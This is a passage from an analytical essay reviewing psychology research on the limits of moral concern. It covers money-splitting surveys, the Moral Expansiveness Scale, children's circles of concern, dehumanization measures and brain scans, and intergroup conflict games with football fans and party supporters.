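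Reported helping also suggests that few corner allocations reflect indifference. The World Poll asked respondents whether they had helped a stranger in the past month. Roughly 60 percent of those who gave strangers almost nothing in the money questions said they had, only about 6 percentage points less than among those who split equally. People may exaggerate how helpful they are, and helping someone find an address takes less sacrifice than giving up $1,000. Still, people with no concern for strangers would have little reason to help one.

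### Answers that seem to be the wrong way round

In 11 percent of decisions, the in-group member got less than half. Cappelen and colleagues suspected that many of these answers were reversed because the respondent had misunderstood the question or the interviewer had swapped the amounts when recording them, though some people may prefer strangers to their relatives.

They checked this against the question about helping a stranger. Among people who gave the stranger up to half of the money, those who gave more were more likely to have helped a stranger, as expected. Among people who gave more than half, those who gave more were less likely to have helped. On this question, respondents who seemed to give the stranger everything therefore resembled those who gave nothing.

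Cappelen and colleagues dealt with this by swapping the two amounts for respondents who never gave the stranger less than half and who gave the stranger more than half in at least half of their answers. This changed 10,318 decisions (5.6 percent of the total) by 4,328 people (6.8 percent of the sample). It can have raised the average in-group share by at most 5.6 percentage points, which would require every changed answer to go from giving the in-group nothing to giving it everything. The researchers found similar results with the original answers, except in an analysis of whether living in a democracy makes people more universalist.

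The swap has a larger effect on the count of corner allocations. The most common pattern among the altered respondents was to give the stranger everything in every question, and after the swap these people count as giving the in-group member everything every time. Some of the 6 percent who look like the most consistent excluders are therefore people whose recorded answers favoured strangers every time. The evidence from helping suggests that the swap was right for many of them, but it can't show which ones, and anyone who really meant to give the stranger everything would now be misclassified.

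### What respondents imagine about the recipients

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026) argue in *How to properly measure moral universalism* that some respondents may split the money equally or unequally for reasons unrelated to how much they care about each group. They mainly criticize the 2022 article, whose American respondents were told to assume that all recipients had the same income. The reasons they describe would shift the splits in different directions.

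A dollar buys more in Ethiopia than in the United States. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne suggest that respondents may give the American more to even out what the two people can buy. If American prices are twice as high, someone who wants both recipients to gain the same amount of goods will give the American two-thirds of the money and look parochial. But someone who wants the money to do the most good may send more abroad, where it buys more. In the formula above, price differences have no effect on the split at ρ = 1, but shift it toward the American when ρ is higher and toward the foreigner when ρ is lower.

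Two people with the same income may also differ in wealth. A family with a modest income in a poor country may own its house and land, while an American family with the same income may be in debt. A respondent who pictures the recipients this way would favour the American, but one who pictures richer Americans with savings would favour the person in the poor country.

Relative status gives a clearer reason to favour the compatriot. An income of $20,000 a year puts an American near the bottom of the US income distribution and a Ugandan near the top of Uganda's. A respondent who judges need by local standards would give the American more, even with equal concern for both.

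The instruction to assume equal incomes may also have made people look more universalist than they are. Few people in very poor countries earn as much as the average American, so a respondent may have pictured the foreigner as Canadian or French. Someone who would give half to a Canadian might not give half to a Ugandan.

The 60-country survey avoids part of this because interviewers said the two recipients had the same standard of living, which covers more than income. Local status could still sway people, and so could the kind of foreigner they imagine. An American who imagines a foreigner with an American standard of living will probably still think of someone from a rich country.

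The last objection is the most serious for anyone looking for a threshold, and it also applies to the 60-country survey. The stranger is a random person from the country and may belong to the in-group. For example, when an American Christian divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American, there is about a 70 percent chance that the random American is also Christian.

A Christian who gives other Christians a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of zero would give a random American an expected weight of 0.7, so at ρ = 1 the fellow Christian would get 1 ÷ 1.7, or 59 percent. A Christian who gives non-Christians a weight of 0.2 would give the fellow Christian 57 percent. If the stranger were certainly not a Christian, the two shares would be 100 and 83 percent. Uncertainty about the stranger's religion shrinks the difference between exclusion and mild concern from 17 percentage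 points to 2, and makes the complete excluder look like someone with a slight preference for their own religion. In a country where 95 percent of people share a religion, an excluder from that majority would give the fellow believer 51 percent and look almost universalist.

A random stranger is more likely to belong to the respondent's own group when that group is large, and this overlap may account for part of the slope in the averages. A respondent's relatives, friends and neighbours make up a tiny part of any country, so the stranger is almost never one of them, but people of the same religion or ethnicity may be most of the population. Respondents favour this second set of people over strangers by a smaller margin. This could mean that shared religion and ethnicity matter less than personal ties, as Cappelen and colleagues suppose, or that the question often pairs two people from the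 same group.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne propose telling respondents that the recipients have comparable purchasing power and similar social standing, and that the stranger does not belong to the group in question. With that last change, the Christian who gives non-Christians no weight would give the fellow Christian all of the money instead of 59 percent. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne have not collected new answers, and they accept that better wording might leave the published results unchanged.

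## Sorting people and other beings into circles of concern

A respondent who gives a foreigner none of $1,000 may still think that foreigners matter. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire in which participants are asked about moral concern directly and can answer that someone deserves none. Answering costs nothing, so a participant who excludes somebody is not doing it to save money.

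Participants sort 30 targets, from a parent to a coral reef, into four zones. The instructions define each zone by how much concern its members deserve and how much responsibility the participant has for them.

| Zone | Score | Concern deserved | Participant's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | 3 | The highest level | A moral obligation and a sense of personal responsibility |
| Outer circle | 2 | Moderate | Greatly reduced |
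| Fringes of moral concern | 1 | Minimal | None |
| Outside the moral boundary | 0 | None | None, and feeling any would be "extreme or nonsensical" |

People have a duty to make sacrifices for those in the outer circle, but not for those on the fringes, who deserve only a little concern. Those one zone further out deserve none. Someone could therefore consistently put a stranger on the fringes and refuse every offer in a discounting task.

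The wording of the lowest zone covers people whose interests the participant ignores as well as things with no interests, such as rocks. Crimston and colleagues included rocks and other objects at first, but dropped them because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of objects.

The 30 scores add up to a total between 0 and 90, and the 117 Americans in the first study averaged 44. The total can't reveal a threshold, because a participant who puts 15 targets in the inner circle and excludes the other 15 scores 45, and so does one who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes and excludes none. The scores for particular targets are more useful.

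### Who lands outside

The targets come in ten groups of three, and six of the groups are human.

| Group | Targets | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Parent, friend, partner or spouse | 2.97 |
| In-group | American citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 2.13 |
| Revered people | US president, soldier, charity worker | 1.80 |
| Stigmatized people | Gay person, person with an intellectual disability, refugee | 1.78 |
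| Out-group | Foreign citizen, member of the opposing party, person of another religion | 1.51 |
| Villains | Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0.37 |

The largest drop, more than a point, is between the out-group and the villains. The next largest, about 0.8, is from family and friends to the in-group. Villains scored less than half the 0.84 average for a redwood, an apple tree and a rose bush. Crimston and colleagues suggest that people may think villains have less capacity to feel, or that they deserve punishment.

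The researchers also dropped participants who ranked villains above their family or in-group, assuming they had not engaged with the task. This rule and the attention checks together removed 9 of 126 people. Even if all nine had given villains the highest possible score, including them would raise the villains' average only to about 0.55, so the rule did not create the drop. But it would exclude anyone who sincerely cares more about a prisoner than about their co-workers.

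A low average could mean that nearly everyone gives villains a little concern, or that most people give them none. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, provide figures that help to separate these possibilities. They cut the scale to ten targets, one from each group, with a murderer as the only villain. They then analysed the answers of 518 Americans whom they had randomly assigned to the long or the short version. On the short version, the murderer's average was 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.98. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of participants who gave the murderer 1, 2 and 3, then

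p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ = 0.71

p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃ = 0.98² + 0.71² ≈ 1.46

Solving these equations gives 0.67 − p₃ as the share of participants who scored the murderer zero. Since no share can be negative, p₃ must lie between about 0.01 and 0.13. So between 54 and 65 percent of participants put the murderer outside the moral boundary. By the same arithmetic, at most 17 percent excluded a person with different religious beliefs, and between 22 and 37 percent excluded an apple tree.

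Most of these participants therefore excluded murderers outright, while more than a third gave them at least minimal concern. But a score of zero isn't the same as a concern weight of zero, because participants had only four zones to choose from. Someone who would give up a dollar to spare a murderer a year of agony might well choose the lowest zone.

The choice of targets may also make a gradual decline in concern look like a threshold. The list goes from people of another religion to murderers, terrorists and child molesters, with no thieves, drunk drivers or former prisoners in between. Even if concern falls smoothly as blame rises, a list that covers only the two ends will show a sudden drop.

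Moral concern may fade gradually even among the villains. On the long version in the 2018 study, the murderer, terrorist and child molester averaged 0.46. If those participants rated the murderer as the short-version participants did, the terrorist and child molester would have averaged about 0.34, roughly half the murderer's score. The comparison is loose because different people answered the two versions.

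### Evildoers as a group of their own

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, gave a Chinese version of the scale to 301 people with an average age of 25. They kept only the 18 human targets and replaced the member of the opposing party with a member of a different organization. They ran a factor analysis, which groups targets whose scores rise and fall together across respondents.

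Respondents also answered nine questions about how close they felt to people anywhere in the world and how much they cared about them. Psychologists call this identification with all humanity. The last column of the table gives its correlation with concern for each group of targets.

| Zhao and colleagues' label | Targets in the group | Average score | Correlation with identification |
|---|---|---|---|
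| Inner circle | Family member, close friend | 2.86 | 0.04 |
| Outer circle | Partner or spouse, co-worker, neighbour, Chinese citizen, soldier, president, charity worker | 2.23 | 0.33 |
| Fringes | Gay person, person with a mental illness, refugee, foreign citizen, person of another religion, member of a different organization | 1.57 | 0.38 |
| Outside the boundary | Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0.18 | −0.01 |

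People who identified more with humanity showed more concern for stigmatized groups and foreigners, but no more concern for evildoers. Each extra point on the six-point identification scale was associated with about 0.28 more concern for the people on the fringes.

The researchers looked for four factors because the scale has four zones, so the result can't show that moral concern comes in four layers. The labels can also mislead. Spouses share a factor with co-workers and the president, but this means only that respondents who scored one of them highly tended to score the others highly, not that people put their spouses in the outer circle.

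But the scale's design did not force the three criminals into a separate group. The outer-circle and fringe factors correlated at 0.68, while the criminals' factor correlated at only 0.01 with the outer circle and 0.10 with the fringes. If Zhao and colleagues had looked for three factors, the outer circle and the fringes would probably have merged, with the criminals remaining separate.

The evidence for a sharp drop in concern is in the averages, which fall by 0.6 or 0.7 from each group to the next and then by 1.4. The separate factor is not evidence of such a drop, because factor analysis uses correlations, which ignore averages. Adding a point to every respondent's score for the three criminals would leave the factors unchanged. The separate factor suggests instead that people differ in their concern for foreigners and in their concern for murderers for different reasons.

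Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the criminals' scores varied so little. They averaged 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so at least about three in five respondents must have put all three criminals outside the boundary. That makes a real link with anything else hard to detect. The American scores for villains varied more. In the first study that Crimston and colleagues ran, they correlated with concern for the out-group (0.42) but not with concern for animals (0.03).

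There is reasonable evidence that wrongdoing lowers concern in a different way from distance. There is much less evidence that wrongdoing removes concern entirely rather than by degrees. A better test would vary closeness and guilt separately, because all the criminals on the scale are strangers and none of the relatives has done anything wrong.

None of these researchers asked participants about a brother who had committed murder. If wrongdoing lowers a person's standing by a fixed amount, such as the 1.1 points that separate villains from the out-group in the American data, the brother would fall from 3 to about 1.9 and still rank above a law-abiding foreigner. If murder puts people in a separate category regardless of their relationship to the participant, he would be near 0.4 with the other murderers.

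Zhao and colleagues also tried to raise identification with humanity in an experiment with 151 people. About half looked at a picture of the Earth and read a text about the human family, and the rest looked at a blank picture and read about it. Afterwards, the average gap between concern for the inner circle and for the fringes was 1.20 in the first group and 1.58 in the second.

That gap leaves out the criminals, so the result is not evidence about them. The participants who saw the Earth had also just answered a question about how they would uphold the human family, which may have suggested how the researchers hoped they would rate foreigners. The four-factor model also fitted this smaller sample less well.

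### Organ donors and effective altruists

Sorting people into a wide circle requires no sacrifice, so it might not reflect a willingness to make one. To test this, Crimston and colleagues described a dictator who plans to wipe out a group unless one volunteer dies in its place. Participants said how many members would have to be at risk before they would volunteer, from fewer than ten to the entire group, or that they would never do it. This resembles the price test, with the participant's own life as the sacrifice.

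Among 289 Americans, total scores on the scale correlated at 0.25 with willingness to die for the eight groups in the scenario, four of which were animals, trees or coral reefs. The correlation was 0.20 for prisoners and 0.17 for people from the participant's home town. The overall correlation accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in willingness, and the sacrifice was again hypothetical.

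Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, gave the social discounting task to 58 ordinary adults and 217 people who had made rare sacrifices for strangers. Those who had given a kidney to a stranger had a log k 1.33 lower than the ordinary adults', so their discount rate was about a quarter as high. On a hyperbola with the 2006 rate of 0.052, the amount given up for person number 100 is 16 percent of the starting value. With a rate a quarter as high, it is 42 percent.

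Aid workers, liver donors and people who had given a kidney to someone they chose also had flatter curves than the ordinary adults. Heroic rescuers and bone marrow donors were not reliably different, but the study included few rescuers, so it could easily have missed a difference.

Even a discounting curve that stays flat out to person 100 doesn't include anyone the participant despises. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, used the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which includes such people. They compared 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, 176 ordinary adults and 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation, wherever the recipients live. The organ donors and effective altruists both showed more concern than ordinary adults for the in-group,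 revered people, stigmatized people, the out-group and villains.

Family and friends were the only human groups that neither organ donors nor effective altruists rated higher than ordinary adults did. Organ donors rated them about the same, and effective altruists rated them lower. Most people already put family and friends in the highest zone, so the ratings had little room to rise. The lower rating from effective altruists is more informative, since it suggests that their concern is flatter partly because they care less about those nearest them.

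Unusually generous people rate criminals higher than other people do, which they would have no reason to do if people excluded criminals by a cutoff unrelated to ordinary generosity. This supports the idea that villains are at the low end of a scale that also includes strangers. The American correlation of 0.42 suggests this, but the Chinese results do not.

But moving a murderer from the lowest zone to the fringes means having only minimal concern for them and no duty to them. Effective altruists also scored highest on a measure of impartial beneficence, the view that one should promote everyone's good without favouring anybody. Someone with that view has reason to include murderers, whatever they feel about them. Organ donors also scored higher than ordinary adults on this measure, but their other moral views were closer to those of ordinary adults. A general philosophy therefore probably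 explains less of organ donors' concern for villains than of effective altruists'.

The effective altruists with wider circles of concern tended to choose charities that do more good, but they did not tend to give more money or time to charity overall. Higher scores on the scale may therefore have more to do with whom people think they should help than with how much they are willing to give up.

### How the question draws the line

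To ask the older yes-or-no question about moral circles, some researchers had participants circle the beings that belonged, and others had them cross out the ones that did not. *Expanding the moral circle* (Laham, 2009) compared the two approaches in three studies. Participants who decided which beings to exclude ended up with larger circles than those who decided which to include. They also then rated various out-groups as more worthy of moral treatment, and the size of their circles statistically accounted for this difference.

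One simple explanation is that people pick only the cases they feel sure about. Suppose Ines's concern for different beings runs from 0 to 1. When asked whom to include, she picks only those above 0.6, and when asked whom to exclude, she picks only those below 0.2. Those between 0.2 and 0.6 are therefore outside her circle under the first instruction and inside it under the second.

If Ines had strong concern for some beings and none for the rest, she would draw the same circle under both instructions. The framing effect therefore suggests that many people feel only some concern for certain beings, or are unsure about them. A yes-or-no question requires people to put these beings either inside or outside the circle, and the wording determines which. Participants who are certain about family members and murderers should still sort them the same way under either instruction.

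A fixed budget can also make people seem to exclude some beings from their concern. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, asked 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among 16 nested circles. The smallest held immediate family, the ninth held all people on all continents, and the largest held all things in existence. Each circle counted only beings not already in a smaller one. The researchers wanted to compare political groups, and found that conservatives gave a larger share of their units to humans.

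Under this rule, every unit for strangers is one fewer for the participant's children. If someone divides the units in proportion to their concern weights, and their weights for the 16 circles add up to 5, a circle with a weight of 0.05 gets one unit. A participant who rounds to multiples of five will give that circle nothing. As with the corner allocations in the 60-country survey, an empty circle may only mean that the participant preferred to give the units to other circles.

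Waytz and colleagues recognised that the limit on units was artificial and ran the task again with 263 people who could hand out as many as they liked. In this version, giving units to strangers takes nothing from anyone else, so an empty circle is harder to attribute to the limit. The totals ranged from 10 to 10^53, so units were clearly not comparable between people, and the researchers relied on proportions instead. Conservatives again gave humans a larger share, though the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.14.

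Like the total on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, the overall score in the 100-unit version does not show boundaries. Waytz and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the units in each circle by the circle's position, from 1 to 16, and adding the results. A participant who gives every circle the same amount scores 850, as does one who gives 50 units to immediate family, 50 to the outermost circle and none to the 14 circles in between.

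Nested circles also cannot show gaps in a person's concern. The circle of all people on all continents includes murderers, so a participant can give it ten units and still put a murderer outside the moral boundary on the other scale. Someone looking only at the nested circles would conclude that this person's concern covers all of humanity.

### Children's circles

Children may use such scales differently as they grow up. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) turned the sorting task into a game for 151 children aged 4 to 10 at a science museum. Each child placed 24 pictures on a mat with three circles, one each for things they really cared about, cared about a little and did not care about at all.

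The average level of concern did not change with age. Younger children tended to put pictures at one extreme or the other, while older children used the middle circle more and excluded fewer beings. Neldner and colleagues interpret this as a shift from seeing inclusion as a yes-or-no matter to seeing it as a matter of degree. Young children may instead have graded feelings but prefer the extremes when they have to choose a circle.

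After the game, each child received six stickers and could privately give some to children who might not get any. Children who showed more concern for people other than villains gave slightly more stickers, even after the researchers controlled for age (a correlation of 0.17). Average concern across all 24 pictures did not predict how many they gave.

Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) argue in *When development constricts our moral circle* that the circle sometimes narrows as people grow up, even though older children had fewer outcasts, which might suggest that it widens. In one study they describe, researchers told children aged 5 to 10 about a child who had fallen or was hungry while a parent, a friend or a stranger stood by. The youngest children in all five countries studied thought that any of these bystanders had to help.

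Older children in the United States and Germany thought that only parents had a duty to help. In India and Japan, older children generally still expected friends and strangers to help, and in Uganda they expected it even more than younger children did. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the sense of duty may narrow in some places because children absorb ideas about individual choice from the adults around them, or because they come to understand that helping one person leaves less time and money for another.

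The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different questions. An American ten-year-old may care a little about a stranger but think that nobody is obliged to help that person. On the adult scale, this would put the stranger on the fringes. As children like this grow up, they leave fewer people outside their circle, but they also think fewer people have a claim on their help. The circle therefore widens if its edge marks where concern ends, and narrows if it marks where duty ends.

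Marshall and colleagues give the sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912 as an example of how people can protect a group from harm but deny it equal rights. Women had priority for the lifeboats, but American women did not then have the same right to vote as men. Researchers who ask about help may therefore draw a different circle of concern than those who ask about rights.

Marshall and colleagues rely on what children say people should do, because they see such judgments as central to the idea of a moral circle and because norms or practical limits can keep people from acting on their judgments. They consider studies of how children actually share and help too unclear to support firm conclusions. They also list children's views of criminals as a subject that needs more research.

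In the museum study, children cared less about villains than about objects such as a plate, and Neldner and colleagues found no sign that this gap changed between the ages of 4 and 10. Over the same years, concern for sick children and people in wheelchairs rose and concern for cats fell. If children simply learned to exclude villains as they learned whom else to care about, one might expect the gap to widen with age. The youngest children already showed it, although a picture of a villain is much easier to reject than a real person who has done something wrong.

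## Groups rated as less than human, and rivals people pay to harm

If moral concern stops at a category line, the boundary between humans and animals is an obvious place to look for it. Propagandists have often put their targets on the animal side. Before the Rwandan genocide, a radio station told its listeners that Tutsis were cockroaches, and in 2013 a founder of Hungary's governing party wrote that the Roma were animals. Most people put murderers outside the moral boundary for their actions, but a group regarded as vermin would be excluded for its members' supposed nature, whatever they had done.

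### A slider under five figures

Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015), in *The Ascent of Man*, measured this view directly using the popular drawing of human evolution, in which five silhouettes lead from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human. Participants moved a slider under the drawing to show how "evolved" they considered the average member of each group, and the researchers converted the position to a score from 0 to 100. Psychologists call such open judgments blatant dehumanization.

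The instructions said bluntly that some people seem "no different than lower animals", but another 96 Americans who received no instructions gave almost the same ratings. Johnson (2023) also found that changing the instructions made no difference, even when the new ones told people that the scale measures blatant dehumanization.

In the first study, 172 Americans rated 13 groups. The table shows some of the results.

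| Group | Average rating | A quarter of raters gave this or less | Middle rating (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | 91.9 | 90 | 100 |
| Americans | 91.5 | 87 | 100 |
| Chinese people | 88.4 | 83 | 100 |
| South Koreans | 86.9 | 81 | 100 |
| Mexican immigrants | 83.7 | 75 | 100 |
| Arabs | 80.9 | 70 | 97.5 |
| Muslims | 77.6 | 60 | 91 |

The average ratings fall gradually from Europeans to Muslims, but few individuals' ratings did. At least half of the raters gave the top score to every group except Arabs and Muslims, so a minority of raters produced most of the decline. For Muslims, the average, quartiles and standard deviation (29.7) imply that the lowest quarter of ratings averaged between about 20 and 40. Another quarter of raters gave them 100.

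In later studies, the researchers subtracted each person's rating of the other group from their rating of their own group. A difference of zero means the person rated the two groups as equally human.

| Group and raters | Average gap | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabs, by Americans | 10.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Arabs, by Americans soon after the Boston Marathon bombings | 15.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
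| Muslims, by British people soon after two Muslim men murdered a soldier | 21.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| Roma, by Hungarians | 29.0 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Members of the Islamic State (ISIS), by Americans | 37.0 | 0 | 29 | 72 |

If people thought of these groups as simply human or not human, the gaps between their ratings of their own group and the other group would cluster at zero and near the maximum. There is a cluster at zero, since in every sample at least a quarter of raters put the other group no lower than their own, even when the other group was ISIS.

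There is little sign of a second pile of answers at the bottom of the scale. At most a quarter of Hungarians rated the Roma more than 50 points below Hungarians. The gaps for ISIS had a standard deviation of 36. It would have been 48 if everyone had answered either 0 or 100 with the same average, and 29 if answers had been spread evenly from 0 to 100. So some people may have clustered at the bottom, but many gave answers in between.

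These ratings fit a two-stage model in which people either rate a group as fully equal or rate it lower, and the lower ratings vary by degree. Exclusion would require a different model, with a line between low ratings and ratings of zero.

The responses clustered at zero may include some from people who hid their opinions, as Kteily and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings also depend on which other groups are on the list. In *Salience Matters*, an article on the scale's filler groups, Johnson found that when the list leaves out the raters' own group, people give lower ratings to groups that stand out more from the others. If the ratings measured a belief that certain people are not human, they should not depend on which other groups are listed.

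### What a low rating predicts

Kteily and colleagues also asked how warm or cold participants felt towards each group, to check whether a low rating was only a vivid way of expressing dislike. Americans who felt colder towards Arabs than towards Americans tended to rate Arabs as less evolved, with a correlation of 0.57. But the ratings still predicted some decisions when the researchers held coldness constant.

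Participants divided a year's immigration visas among five groups that had applied in equal numbers. They gave Arabs 14 percent on average, while an equal division would have given them 20. Before adjusting for how coldly participants felt toward Arabs, those who rated Arabs' humanity 21 points further below Americans' gave Arabs a share of visas about 3.5 percentage points smaller. Participants who gave Arabs lower ratings also felt less anger at a story in which police arrested an Arab teenager for shoplifting and sent his white friend home.

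Participants also divided a real 50-cent bonus between victims of the Boston bombings and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. People who rated Arabs as less human gave less to the drone victims, but this link disappeared after adjusting for how coldly they felt toward Arabs. The Hungarian results were stronger, because ratings of the Roma predicted support for discrimination and for spending less on integration even after adjusting for dislike.

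In the ISIS study, participants divided money between libraries and schools in American Muslim communities and extra police surveillance there. People who rated ISIS as less evolved gave more to surveillance, even after the researchers accounted for dislike. Kteily and colleagues had expected this because people who think a group cannot reason would see schooling as wasted on it.

None of these outcomes can show that people gave a group's welfare zero weight, because the visas and donations came from fixed budgets. The analyses also fitted straight lines, which would hide a sudden drop in concern below a certain rating.

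### A missing brain response

A brain-scanning experiment seemed to offer better evidence that moral concern stops at a threshold. In *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, Harris and Fiske (2006) used the stereotype content model, which sorts groups into four clusters by how warm and how competent people judge them to be. They expected people to dehumanize only the groups seen as both hostile and incompetent, such as drug addicts and homeless people.

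Ten participants looked at 48 photographs of people from the four clusters while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is usually active when someone thinks about another person, responded to three of the clusters but not to the photographs of addicts and homeless people. Those photographs produced activity in the insula and the amygdala, which the researchers linked to disgust.

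In a second experiment, 12 students looked at objects, which also did not activate the region. Money was an exception, and participants said it made them think of wealthy people, according to the magazine The Psychologist. Harris and Fiske concluded that people seem to dehumanize members of some groups, but said the evidence would need replication and extension.

A gradual decline can look like a switch, with a response in three clusters and none in the fourth. With ten participants, an average response counts as significant at the usual 5 percent level only if it is at least 2.3 standard errors above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the responses to the four clusters are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. The cut-off is then about 0.45, so only the first three pass. The researchers would report activity in three clusters and none in the fourth, although the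 responses fall in equal steps.

Harris and Fiske later described the response as reduced. In *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, they found the weaker response again when participants guessed the age of each person in the photographs. When other participants judged which foods the person would like, the region responded to the despised groups as well. The weaker response therefore probably means that the viewer was not thinking about the person's mind at that moment. Someone who hurries past a homeless man may also fail to think about his mind without believing that he has none.

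Larger comparisons also point to differences of degree. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* pools 116 comparisons from brain-scanning experiments, 25 of them about empathy. In those 25, the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex was more consistently active when people empathized with members of their own group than with outsiders. This difference across experiments cannot show that any one person's response was absent.

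In *Denying humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) scanned participants while they rated ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats, on the evolution scale and three other scales, including dislike. The lower a participant placed a group on the evolution scale, the more active parts of the left frontal and parietal cortex were. Activity in a different region varied with dislike. This supports the claim that dehumanization is more than strong dislike, and suggests that the judgment is graded.

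### Human enough to blame

The psychologist Harriet Over doubts that dehumanization explains much cruelty. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), she pointed out that people compare those they admire to animals too, and that propagandists who call their victims rats also call them criminals, traitors and conspirators, accusations that only make sense against humans. Much cruelty, such as public humiliation, also makes sense only if the victim can feel shame.

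Her objection has experimental support. Research on the subtler forms of dehumanization often tests whether people deny other groups certain human traits. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) lists civility, refinement, moral sensibility, rationality and maturity as examples of traits thought to separate humans from animals. These are all good qualities, which people tend to credit to their own side.

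Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) therefore added undesirable traits that people also consider human, such as being corrupt or jealous. Participants who rated political opponents, immigrants and criminals attributed the desirable human traits more to their own group and the undesirable ones more to the other group. This suggests that people see despised groups as bad but fully human.

Some later studies support this view. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) states its result in its title. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (2025) raises the same doubt about infrahumanization, the tendency to see outsiders as having fewer uniquely human emotions, such as pride and melancholy.

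Over's objection also fits some of the results in *The Ascent of Man*. Participants who rated ISIS lowest on the evolution scale were especially likely to call its members immature, irresponsible and irrational, and many also thought ISIS members lacked morals. People make these criticisms of humans who don't behave as humans should. The British participants who rated Muslims lowest were more likely to want the soldier's killers executed and to hope that they would "rot in hell", a fate people don't wish on an animal that has attacked someone.

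Dehumanization researchers Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) replied in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* that Over had attacked a straw man version of their theory. They argued that dehumanizing people means seeing them as lacking humanness to some degree. Someone can then see a group as human enough to be guilty but still less human than their own.

In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) thought that Over made some good points but attacked an exaggerated version of the research. They suggested treating humanity as a category built around a typical example. Most people agree that a penguin is a bird but consider it a worse example than a robin. In the same way, a person might accept that the Roma are human but think of them as poor examples.

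These replies defend the concept of dehumanization by giving up the idea of a sharp line between human and less than human. If humanness comes in degrees, evidence that people dehumanize a group does not show that they have put it in a separate category that is owed no moral concern.

The measures also seem to record different things. Among Americans who rated Arabs, the evolution scale correlated at only 0.20 with the denial of human emotions and at −0.08 with the denial of uniquely human traits. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (2026), a study of how children judge gender-nonconforming peers, reviews cases in which people rate a group low on the evolution scale without denying it human emotions or traits. The scale may therefore measure something like contempt for a group's way of life. Such contempt could still affect how people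 treat the group, but saying that people feel it is a weaker claim than saying they don't see the group's members as people.

The historical evidence is mixed. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (2022) examines how Nazi propagandists described Jewish people's minds between 1927 and 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, they referred less and less to Jews' capacity to feel. After the killing began, they referred more to Jews' capacity to plan and intend. The first change would make it easier to ignore Jews' suffering, which corresponds to giving their welfare a weight of zero. The second presents them as a dangerous enemy, which gives people a reason to want to harm them, and that corresponds to a weight below zero.

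### Harm as an optional extra

Fighting for one's group usually both helps its members and hurts the other side, so a soldier's sacrifice doesn't show which of the two he wanted. *“In-group love” and “out-group hate”* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduced a game that separates the two motives. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) later used it with real rivals. Two teams of three play, and each player has three options. The table shows what each option adds to everyone's payoff in the 2015 version.

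| Option | The player | Each of 2 teammates | Each of 3 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | €40 | €0 | €0 |
| Help one's own team | €20 | €20 | €0 |
| Help one's own team and hurt the other | €20 | €20 | −€20 |

Write α_G for the player's weight on a teammate and α_O for the weight on an opponent. If each euro counts equally, the three options are worth

40, 20 + 40α_G, and 20 + 40α_G − 60α_O

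The last option beats the second only if α_O, the weight the player gives opponents, is below zero. Adding harm doesn't raise the cost of helping, so even slight hostility makes the last option more attractive. A player who gives opponents any positive weight should prefer the second, and a player who is indifferent to them has no reason to prefer either.

In an older version of the game, players could only keep the money or choose the option that also hurts the other team. Such a player fights if

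α_G > 0.5 + 1.5α_O

With a weight of 0.7 for teammates and 0.1 for opponents, the right-hand side is 0.65, so the player fights people whose welfare they value. *Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?* uses a similar model to test whether people will invest heavily in a conflict without hatred.

Halevy and colleagues found that most players in artificial teams did not want to do harm. Players put about 30 percent of their money into helping their team when this necessarily hurt the other team, but only about 6 percent into the harmful option when they could help without hurting.

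Strangers in a laboratory have little reason to hate each other, so Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs. Each fan played in a team with two fans of the same club, against fans of the same club, a club with no special rivalry, or a historic rival. In another version of the game, the third option gave each opponent €20 instead of taking it away. Players could then help the other team for free, so those who chose to help only their own team were withholding the gift.

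The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,550 students who supported one of Germany's four mainstream parties. Some students faced supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), whom mainstream voters saw as morally opposed to them.

The next table shows what percentage of the players who contributed at all chose to harm or to withhold help. The percentages come from the fitted regressions.

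| Opponents | Harmed them | Withheld free help |
|---|---|---|
| Fans of the same club | 33% | 13% |
| Fans of a club with no special rivalry | 22% | 37% |
| Fans of a historic rival | 33% | 67% |
| Supporters of the same party | 11% | 15% |
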